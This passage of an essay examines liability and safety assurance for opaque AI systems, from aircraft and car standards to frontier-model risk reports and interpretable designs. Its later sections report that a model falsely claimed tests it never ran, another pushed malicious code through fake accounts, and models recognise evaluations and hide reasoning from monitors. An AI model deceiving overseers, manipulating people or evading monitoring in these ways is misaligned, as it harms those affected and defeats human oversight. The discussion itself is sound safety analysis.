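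It would be unreasonable to expect a doctor to check the reasoning of a network that nobody can read. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (2018), Price proposes that doctors and hospitals instead check the developer's expertise and whether outsiders have validated the model. A hospital can make these checks even when the model is opaque, and a jury can judge whether it did. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry instead that malpractice law will eventually push doctors to defer to machines that outperform them. They would change the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

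A patient's lawyer could cite the credit and software rules to support the narrow claim that opacity removed a safeguard, the doctor's own check. The rules are weak evidence for the broader claim that the law already treats opacity as a defect. The credit rules protect a person's chance to contest a decision, and the FDA's condition protects a doctor's independent judgment. In both cases, an explanation computed afterwards may be enough, even if the model is no more readable or accurate than before.

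Even this claim needs evidence that reasons would have helped. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting the areas that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference between the two drops could have been chance. A maker could argue from this result that the doctor would have followed the bad advice even with an explanation. The patient's lawyer could reply that highlighted areas on an X-ray are a poor explanation, and that a model that gave reasons a doctor could follow might have done better.

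## Safety cases: approving aircraft, cars and frontier models that cannot be read

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to persuade a regulator that it is safe. Philip Koopman's complaint that nobody could show Toyota's throttle software was safe would therefore count for more with an aviation regulator than it did with a judge. Regulators mostly treat a network's opacity as missing evidence and ask what the maker can offer instead, rather than rejecting the network outright.

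### A forklift that stops for people

Makers of dangerous systems often set out their reasons for believing a system is safe in a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes it as a set of claims about a system, justified by an argument based on evidence.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless forklift in its warehouse. It claims that the forklift will not hit anyone who walks into an aisle. It argues that a camera and a trained network detect people up to 8 meters away, and that the forklift can stop within 3 meters. Its evidence is brake tests and 3,000 staged trials in which the network detected every employee who stepped into the aisle.

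If the network misses a proportion p of people, the chance of 3,000 detections in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/3,000. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than one person in 1,000.

Then an inspector watches the recordings and notices that every employee wore an orange vest. Perhaps the network has learned to detect vests. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because the argument fails unless somebody can answer it.

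If a programmer had written the detection rule, the inspector could check whether it mentioned orange. She can't check the network's weights in the same way, but the company can still answer her. It could repeat the trials with people in dark coats, ban anyone without a vest from the warehouse, or fit a laser scanner that stops the forklift for any solid object. The ban would work because it narrows the system's scope, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) words the main claim about an AI system so that it applies only "while operating within its defined scope".

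Opacity is more dangerous when nobody has thought of the doubt. An engineer reading a written rule may notice the word "orange" without looking for it, but a tester will find the problem only if someone thinks to include a person without a vest. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must follow from the stated claims. The forklift company would then have to add some claims it had left out, such as that the floor is dry and that nobody steps out less than 3 meters ahead. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also recommends assurance cases as a systematic way to find such assumptions, but treats unknown edge cases as a separate problem. It also proposes that manufacturers build their cases from their suppliers' cases. A forklift company that buys its network would then inherit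 any doubt the supplier had missed.

### What flight software normally has to show

Regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish this because, by the forklift calculation, it would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000.

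So regulators ask for evidence that the engineers specified the right behavior for flight software and wrote code that does exactly that. They don't ask for a measured failure rate. For the most critical software, the usual standard, DO-178C, relies heavily on two kinds of evidence.

One is requirement tracing. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that no requirement calls for, since it might do something unexpected in flight.

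The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the left wheel (B) or the right wheel (C) is on the ground:

A and (B or C).

The strictest level requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Four of the eight combinations are enough.

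| Lever | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | allowed |
| no | yes | no | blocked |
| yes | no | no | blocked |
| yes | no | yes | allowed |

The top two rows differ only in the lever. The first and third differ only in the left wheel, and the bottom two only in the right wheel. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first test would fail.

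Suppose a trained network has to find the runway in a camera image. Every weight traces to the single requirement "find the runway" and to nothing narrower. If the network has also learned to respond to motorways, engineers cannot identify the unwanted weights and delete them.

Coverage is even less informative. The code that runs the network has very few branches, and one photograph will normally exercise practically all of them. The engineers can report full coverage after a single test, but they have only shown that the computer multiplies correctly. (They could count each unit as a branch instead. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits.)

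This is a bigger problem than the one with Toyota's untestable functions, because a network passes the measurement easily and the result is worthless.

### Europe's substitute: assurance of the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to replace the missing evidence with evidence about training. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers software that assists pilots or works with them, and sets objectives for "learning assurance".

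The company would first describe the conditions in which the runway detector will operate, such as runway slopes, sun angles and snow cover. It would then show that its images represent those conditions and are labeled correctly. After training, it would test the network on images that were not used in training. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, so the company would finally check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it tested.

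The company also has to say how well the test results should carry over to new images. One standard result in statistics is that, for a network tested on n independent images, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²).

To be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than one percentage point worse than the measured one, the company needs about 15,000 images. These must come from many landings, because neighboring frames of one landing are nearly identical and therefore not independent. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would collect 15,000 images in just over eight minutes, but they would not be enough. An error of one percentage point is also enormous compared with one failure in a billion hours, so the company still needs some other protection against the remaining errors.

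EASA sets different explainability objectives depending on who needs the explanation. Developers and accident investigators need information about how the system produced its results, including records of what it did in flight. A pilot needs a much shorter explanation, in time to act on it. During a landing, a pilot could use the message "Runway position unreliable: camera obscured", but not a list of the pixels that most influenced the system's output.

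EASA does not assume that anyone will fully explain the network. Partly for that reason, its approach includes measures to reduce the remaining risk. For example, the company might add a monitor that compares the network's runway position with satellite navigation and hands control to the pilot if they disagree. Opacity is then a known gap in the safety case that another part of the aircraft has to cover.

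In November 2025 EASA proposed to turn this guidance into formal specifications. Since 2019, European and American industry groups have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and approve aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The work concentrates on models whose weights stay fixed in flight and excludes the harder case of systems that keep learning as they fly.

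### Proving a property of a network nobody has interpreted

For some small networks, engineers can do better than testing. ACAS Xu is a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

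In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved statements about these networks that cover infinitely many situations. One is that "clear of conflict" should not get the lowest score whenever another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying toward the drone at high speed.

A much smaller network shows how such a proof can work. Suppose it has one input d, between 0 and 1, and two units:

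h₁ = max(0, 2d − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2d), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂.

We can prove that y is never more than 1 by splitting the inputs into two groups. If d is at least 0.5, the second unit is zero and y = 2d − 1, which is at most 1. If d is below 0.5, the first unit is zero and y = 1 − 2d, which is also at most 1. The two groups cover every value of d, and the proof doesn't require knowing what h₁ represents.

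Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which give too many combinations to check separately. The Reluplex software searches for a counterexample, a situation in which the network would give the forbidden advice, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved the statement. Reluplex proved the head-on statement for all 42 networks to which that statement applied. It found a counterexample to another statement, about which advice may follow an earlier "weak left", so the method can also expose mistakes.

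These proofs show that an opaque network can provably satisfy a safety requirement, so a lawyer would be wrong to argue that this network's opacity rules out all guarantees about it.

But the guarantee's usefulness depends on which statement is proved. In the head-on example, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in under a second. A proof that the drone won't report "clear of conflict" at that point is useful, but if the two are at the same height, any advice comes too late. Engineers also need statements that cover earlier moments, and some of those are much harder to prove. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore proposed keeping part of the original table as a backup for situations in which they could not prove that the networks agreed with it.

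The proof also has to describe the computer accurately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that made some image classifiers violate their proved properties, because the proofs assumed exact arithmetic and computers round numbers.

The main obstacle to using this method on Uber's classifier is writing down the requirement. "The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" is a statement about the network's inputs, but no one can write a formula that picks out exactly those images that contain a pedestrian, which is why Uber needed to train a network. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove something weaker, such as that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof would not rule out labelling a woman as a bicycle, because it does not establish that the original label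 is correct.

### What the car standards ask for

Koopman was the main author of the first version of UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles. It requires a company to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It does not set a required number of test miles or detection rate.

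For parts that use machine learning, the company must argue that its training and test data fit the places where the car will drive, and that small changes in the input won't cause large errors. It must also consider what retraining might break. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology, so an unreadable network is acceptable if the rest of the argument is good enough.

UL 4600 also requires companies to track whether the assumptions in their safety cases hold on the road. For example, a company that assumed its classifier gives each object a stable label could count how often labels change. In Tempe the label changed repeatedly in about four seconds. If that had happened often on earlier trips, Uber would have seen the problem in such a count long before the crash, without any explanation of the model's weights.

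ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It builds on two older standards, one for broken parts, such as a failed sensor, and one for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. A classifier that misses a pedestrian fits the second better. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers start from what the whole vehicle must do and work out what the AI part must achieve, for example a maximum rate of missed pedestrians within 50 meters. They must then manage the data, analyze likely errors, test the part and monitor it after the car goes on sale. Explainability is one of several properties that can support their safety argument.

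Both documents are voluntary in the United States, but they could matter in a lawsuit, as MISRA's voluntary coding rules did in the Toyota cases. A lawyer who obtains the safety case for a crashed car can compare its assumptions with the accident. If the company assumed that people cross at crosswalks, the lawyer can point to that specific fault in its reasoning without having to blame the network's opacity.

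### Guarding the network instead of trusting it

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a large network well enough to trust it with a critical job. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they contrast trying to make the network itself trustworthy with trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that can stop it from doing harm. They emphasize the second approach, where most of the safety case is about the surrounding parts, which engineers can analyze in the usual way.

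The forklift's laser scanner is a guard of this kind. It measures the distance to the nearest solid object and cuts the power if the distance is too short, so it doesn't have to recognize people.

A simple guard is also less likely than a second network to share the first network's mistakes. If the network and a second network guarding it each missed one person in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same person only once in a million. But two networks trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same ones. If the guard misses one in ten of the people whom the first network misses, both will miss one person in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

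Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way around this for a guard simple enough that it may have no relevant faults at all. Let p be the rate at which the network fails and q the probability that the guard has any such fault. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails every time the network does. Even then, the probability that both fail is at most

p × q.

If engineers can justify a q of one in 1,000 by analyzing the guard, they get their one in a million without assuming that the mistakes are unrelated. They can't make this argument for a guard that is itself a large network, because nobody would believe it is probably free of faults.

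This is the best answer to the claim that opacity must defeat a safety case. It would also have helped the victim's relatives in Tempe, because a lawyer can easily explain to a jury that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which could have acted as a guard.

The approach works less well when the guard has to interpret the scene. A forklift can stop for any solid object, but a car on a highway can't brake for every overpass and plastic bag, as Ford pointed out in defense of its cruise control. To distinguish a bag from a child, the guard probably needs machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest ways to rely less on machine learning, such as using different kinds of sensors and limiting each network to a narrow set of conditions.

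A simple guard is even harder to find for a general-purpose language model. A separate program can stop the model from spending money or deleting files, but no instrument measures whether advice is harmful or research is subtly wrong. The companies often use another language model to judge this.

### Frontier models: mostly behavior, with some glimpses inside

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have started to publish arguments that resemble safety cases, and Anthropic's are especially detailed. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the risk that a model used widely inside a powerful organization will act on its own to cause harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic split this risk into how likely the model is to try and how likely it is to succeed despite monitoring and security.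 It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Nearly all the evidence on whether the model would try came from its behavior. Anthropic had audited the model, monitored its training, watched it at work inside the company and compared it with earlier models. Anthropic wrote that it was also "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of work it had done examining the insides of recent models' networks.

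Anthropic also described a case in which good behavior would not be enough to show that a model was safe. A model might have harmful aims but not act on them for months because it could not risk getting caught. The company thought this very unlikely for its earlier models because tests suggested that they were not good enough at hiding things. It used these tests in both halves of its argument, since a model that conceals its aims poorly will probably conceal its actions poorly too. If the tests are wrong, both halves are weaker.

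By August the argument looked even more like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Four smaller claims support this one, covering earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the training of the current models, and the results of the alignment assessment. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

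A reader can challenge such claims one at a time. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out a weakness in the claim that known misalignment does little expected harm. Anthropic published the report before it had reviewed the transcripts of a serious incident in July during a security test of its model Mythos 5.

It is less clear how the claims add up to a rating. In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, it did so even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. That may have been sensible, since a surprising incident is a reason to doubt one's arguments. But Bloomfield and Rushby would want the final rating to follow from the stated claims,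 and it did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such marginal judgments "a function of vibes", although he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

Outside review is also weaker than in aviation, where the regulator can refuse approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

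The September system card gives more space to evidence from inside the model. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into English sentences, and had an AI investigator look for places where these differed from what the model wrote. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its new strategy won "decisively" in its test runs. It had not run any tests and had no way to run them. The tool's translation of its internal activity at that point included sentences about inventing an experiment.

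This evidence is useful because it suggests that the false report was more than a slip, but it is far from an inspection of the whole model. Anthropic applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version. Anthropic found nothing it considered a sign of significant misalignment. An English sentence produced by a second network could also be wrong, and a judge would ask about its error rate, as with the wheel feature. For now, internal evidence mainly serves to check the behavioral tests, and the overall rating still depends mostly on behavior.

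### When the model may know it is a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the same laboratory test would not have revealed this. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to cheat, so an investigator could look for it in the code.

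A language model may also behave differently in a test, although no one programmed it to do so. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of "evaluation awareness", meaning signs that a model recognizes a test. The model did not always mention this in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic's tool picked up such signs in a simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The tool's sentences described a graded exercise, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned a test. The model behaved well, repeatedly directing the user toward friends and a therapist.

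Rates of test awareness seem to be rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to something the model did. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

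The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. In one of the paper's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This weakens the argument, which makers of opaque products have relied on since the New Jersey breath-test case, that nobody needs to look inside a machine that passes its tests. The argument assumes that the machine works the same way in a test as in use. That assumption was reasonable for the Alcotest, which cannot tell a technician's sample from a driver's breath and respond differently. It is much less safe for a model whose reasoning often addresses whether it is being tested.

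Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful action. By the forklift calculation, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.3%. But suppose that in 960 of those tests the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, and that this could have improved its behavior. Only the other 40 tests show directly what it does when it doesn't consider this, and 40 tests with no harmful action only rule out a rate above about 7% at the same confidence level. Over a million similar tasks in which the model doesn't consider that it might be in an evaluation, the 0.3% limit allows for up to 3,000 harmful actions and the 7% limit for about 70,000.

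The 96% figure comes from one set of tests, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it, so the figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly when nobody is testing it. The test results might carry over well to ordinary use if the model considered the same possibility just as often there. But Anthropic's June system card reports that reasoning about graders, at least, is less common in deployment than in training.

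Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. The July incident took place in one of AISI's own tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

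Newer models behaved better in such experiments, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. The two explanations predict different behavior in real use, and the test scores alone can't show which is correct.

AISI found that it is also getting harder to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning instead of its weights. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026),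 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

More realistic tests would help, but more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the model may recognize those too. Records of real use would also help, because they can reveal what short tests miss. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterward, in monitored use. But a company that depends on such records has to let people use the model before it can complete its safety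 case.

Examining a model's internals can help check whether its test results are reliable. In its June system card, Anthropic describes experiments in which it suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated and observed the model's behavior. If a model behaves worse when these representations are suppressed, its ordinary test results probably overstated how well it behaves. Experimenters have to find the right representations, but they don't have to understand the rest of the network.

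## Interpretable models as a reasonable alternative design

Many American states require an injured person to propose a better design. If the product uses an opaque model, the obvious alternative is a model that people can read. Such a model is fairly easy to find for loan applications. For pictures, only partly readable models exist, and nobody seems to have a workable one yet for a general-purpose chatbot.

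### Loans, bail and other tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Rudin (2018) called it a myth that a more readable model must be less accurate. Rudin was thinking mainly of tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Another program, CORELS, found three rules that predict arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

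CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

A short list also leaves less room for mistakes in the input. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

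1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

COMPAS is an awkward example of opacity, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its maker published it, so the obstacle is secrecy. Her work on New York's electrical grid is a better illustration. Her team tried to predict failures from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

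Rudin argues that when data are noisy, many different models perform about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, so the fine distinctions in a complicated model are often worthless. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) applies this argument to bail, health care and loans, and concludes that black boxes perform no better than interpretable models. Rudin's later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), concedes that the effect may be weaker when the data are not noisy. Recognizing a pedestrian in daylight probably involves little noise, since almost everyone agrees on the answer.

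Newer comparisons mostly use additive models, which are more flexible than three rules. An additive model calculates

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a curve that an engineer can draw. A bank's scorecard is a crude version, with steps instead of curves. Many additive models also include terms for pairs of factors, such as high card balances combined with a short credit history. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

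Additive models do worse in larger comparisons. TabArena, a public leaderboard, ranks methods on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, as in chess. *TabArena* (2025) reports a score of 1,292 for the best-known additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), and 1,532 for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 31, 2026, EBM was at 1,254, LightGBM at 1,411 and the new leader, Kumo-Tabular, at 1,957. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network that is trained in advance on many tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training.

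On the usual Elo scale, a method that leads by Δ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%.

Lawyers would also need to know how large the differences in accuracy are. The leaderboard estimates how far each method's error could fall if one switched to the best method for each dataset. The average is about 21% for EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. So for every 100 errors the best method makes, EBM makes roughly 126, LightGBM 121 and Kumo-Tabular 105, though these figures are imprecise because they average over different kinds of error. A lender that uses LightGBM would have trouble defending its opacity by citing accuracy, while one that uses Kumo-Tabular could point to a real advantage over EBM.

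An additive model may do better in unfamiliar conditions, where many accidents happen. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, cut regions out of 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing regions. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM. They did not run this test on the foundation models, which would now be the stronger comparison.

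An expert for the injured person would probably have to train several readable models on the company's own data, so the lawyer would need a court order for the data as well as the model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the kind of task that includes approving or refusing a loan. The gap between readable and opaque models also varies a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readable network in *XNNTab* (2025) scored 0.002 higher than XGBoost, an opaque tree-based method, on one dataset and 0.064 lower on another.

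The company could reply that the alternative is not actually readable. An additive model with 30 factors has 435 possible pairs, each with its own graph. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM's graphs are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's replacement allows only simple bumps. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with pair terms. Additive models also do worse when the answer depends on many factors at once, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

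### Pictures and driving

A curve for each pixel would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Researchers have instead built networks with an intermediate stage that people can understand. A concept-based model first scores named concepts, such as "wheels" and "upright body", and then calculates the label from those scores with a simple formula. If the label is wrong, an engineer can see which concept's score caused the error.

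When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design on bird photographs in 2020, the concept-based model named the wrong species about 20% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays it did no worse than the ordinary network. Rudin describes a related design that compares parts of a picture with parts of the training pictures. It can label a bird a sparrow because its throat resembles a particular sparrow's throat. She calls these networks approximately as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. In bird tests by her colleagues Chen, Li and others, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points.

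Losing 3.5 percentage points of accuracy may be acceptable in a bird guide. But if a pedestrian detector misses 1% of people, an interpretable version that is 3.5 points less accurate would miss 4.5%, more than four times as many.

These networks are also only partly readable. A concept-based detector might output "wheels: 0.9", but an ordinary opaque network computes that score. The score can also carry information unrelated to wheels, if that improved the network's predictions during training.

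The overall structure of driving software can also be more or less readable. In a modular car, separate programs detect objects, plan a path and steer, and engineers write some of the rules. In an end-to-end car, a single network learns to turn sensor data into steering and braking. A modular design is feasible, since companies have built many such cars. Uber's car in Tempe labeled each object before deciding what to do, which is why investigators could list its mistakes. An end-to-end network may have no labels to record. But the Uber car killed a woman even though it labeled objects, so the causation problem remains.

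There is some evidence that written rules can compete with learned ones. In 2023, a planner built mainly on written rules won the nuPlan competition. However, the organizers supplied the positions of other road users, so the planners didn't have to find them. Learned planners have also improved since. Comparing whole cars is harder because two cars with different software usually also differ in their sensors, training data and roads.

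Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, argues that product liability may push makers away from readable designs. If engineers write a braking rule with a bug, fixing the bug once it is found usually costs little, so a court that weighs risk against cost will almost always call it a defect. If a network learned to brake from examples, the court can ask only whether the maker tested it enough. A maker could therefore face a looser standard by choosing the less readable method. Lerch suggests that courts should accept a learned approximation only if a correct solution would be too expensive or take too long to compute. Under that test, a written rule would become the required alternative wherever one was practical. A written rule might be practical for stopping at a red light once the car has identified it, but the car would still need a network to identify the light.

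### Language models built to be readable

Nobody can write rules or draw curves for everything ChatGPT does. Some researchers have instead changed how they train language models.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes training transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with most of their weights set to zero. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to many others and takes part in unrelated tasks. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

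Researchers trained sparse and ordinary models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the part of the network that performs a task, called a circuit, a program froze as many units as it could at their average values while preserving the model's performance on that task. The units that were not frozen made up the circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

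The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Anyone who understands the circuit can see that a long list dilutes this average. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Someone reading the circuit could therefore find the fault before it harmed anyone, and a plaintiff would need to argue that a readable alternative makes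 this possible.

Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model answers a question for a tenth of a cent, a sparse one would cost between ten cents and a dollar. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took roughly a day of a researcher's work, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But a court could hardly call a chatbot a reasonable alternative if it costs at least 100 times as much to run.

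Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has a cheaper approach. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the company's language model can trace each word or word fragment it produces to the text it was given, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. Trained on 1.35 trillion of these fragments, the model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much. A follow-up, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), describes how the company took a prompt that made the model write instructions for explosives, identified the concepts behind the answer, and suppressed them without retraining the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), published in June, reports that ability and interpretability both improved as the company trained larger models over a thousandfold range of computing power.

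These results weaken the assumption that a readable model must be less capable. However, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* describes the design as an ordinary model with a layer of concepts just before the output. If that is right, most of the computation is as hard to read as in an ordinary model. The post's writer also worried that the company had trained the model to display suitable concepts, which might not be what causes its answers. The explosives test partly answers this worry, since suppressing the concepts did change the answer. For a lawsuit over ChatGPT, the bigger problem is that Steerling has only 8 billion parameters, and Guide Labs compares it with other models of about that size. The injured person's expert would have to show that Steerling, or a larger version of it, could do ChatGPT's job.

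### Reading an ordinary model after training

Other methods leave the model as it is and try to explain it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer, h, as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Each v is a direction like the "wheel" feature that an expert might look for in a pedestrian detector. There may be millions of these directions, but nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Researchers name each feature after looking at what activates it. The sum only approximates h, and the model still uses the part that the sum leaves out.

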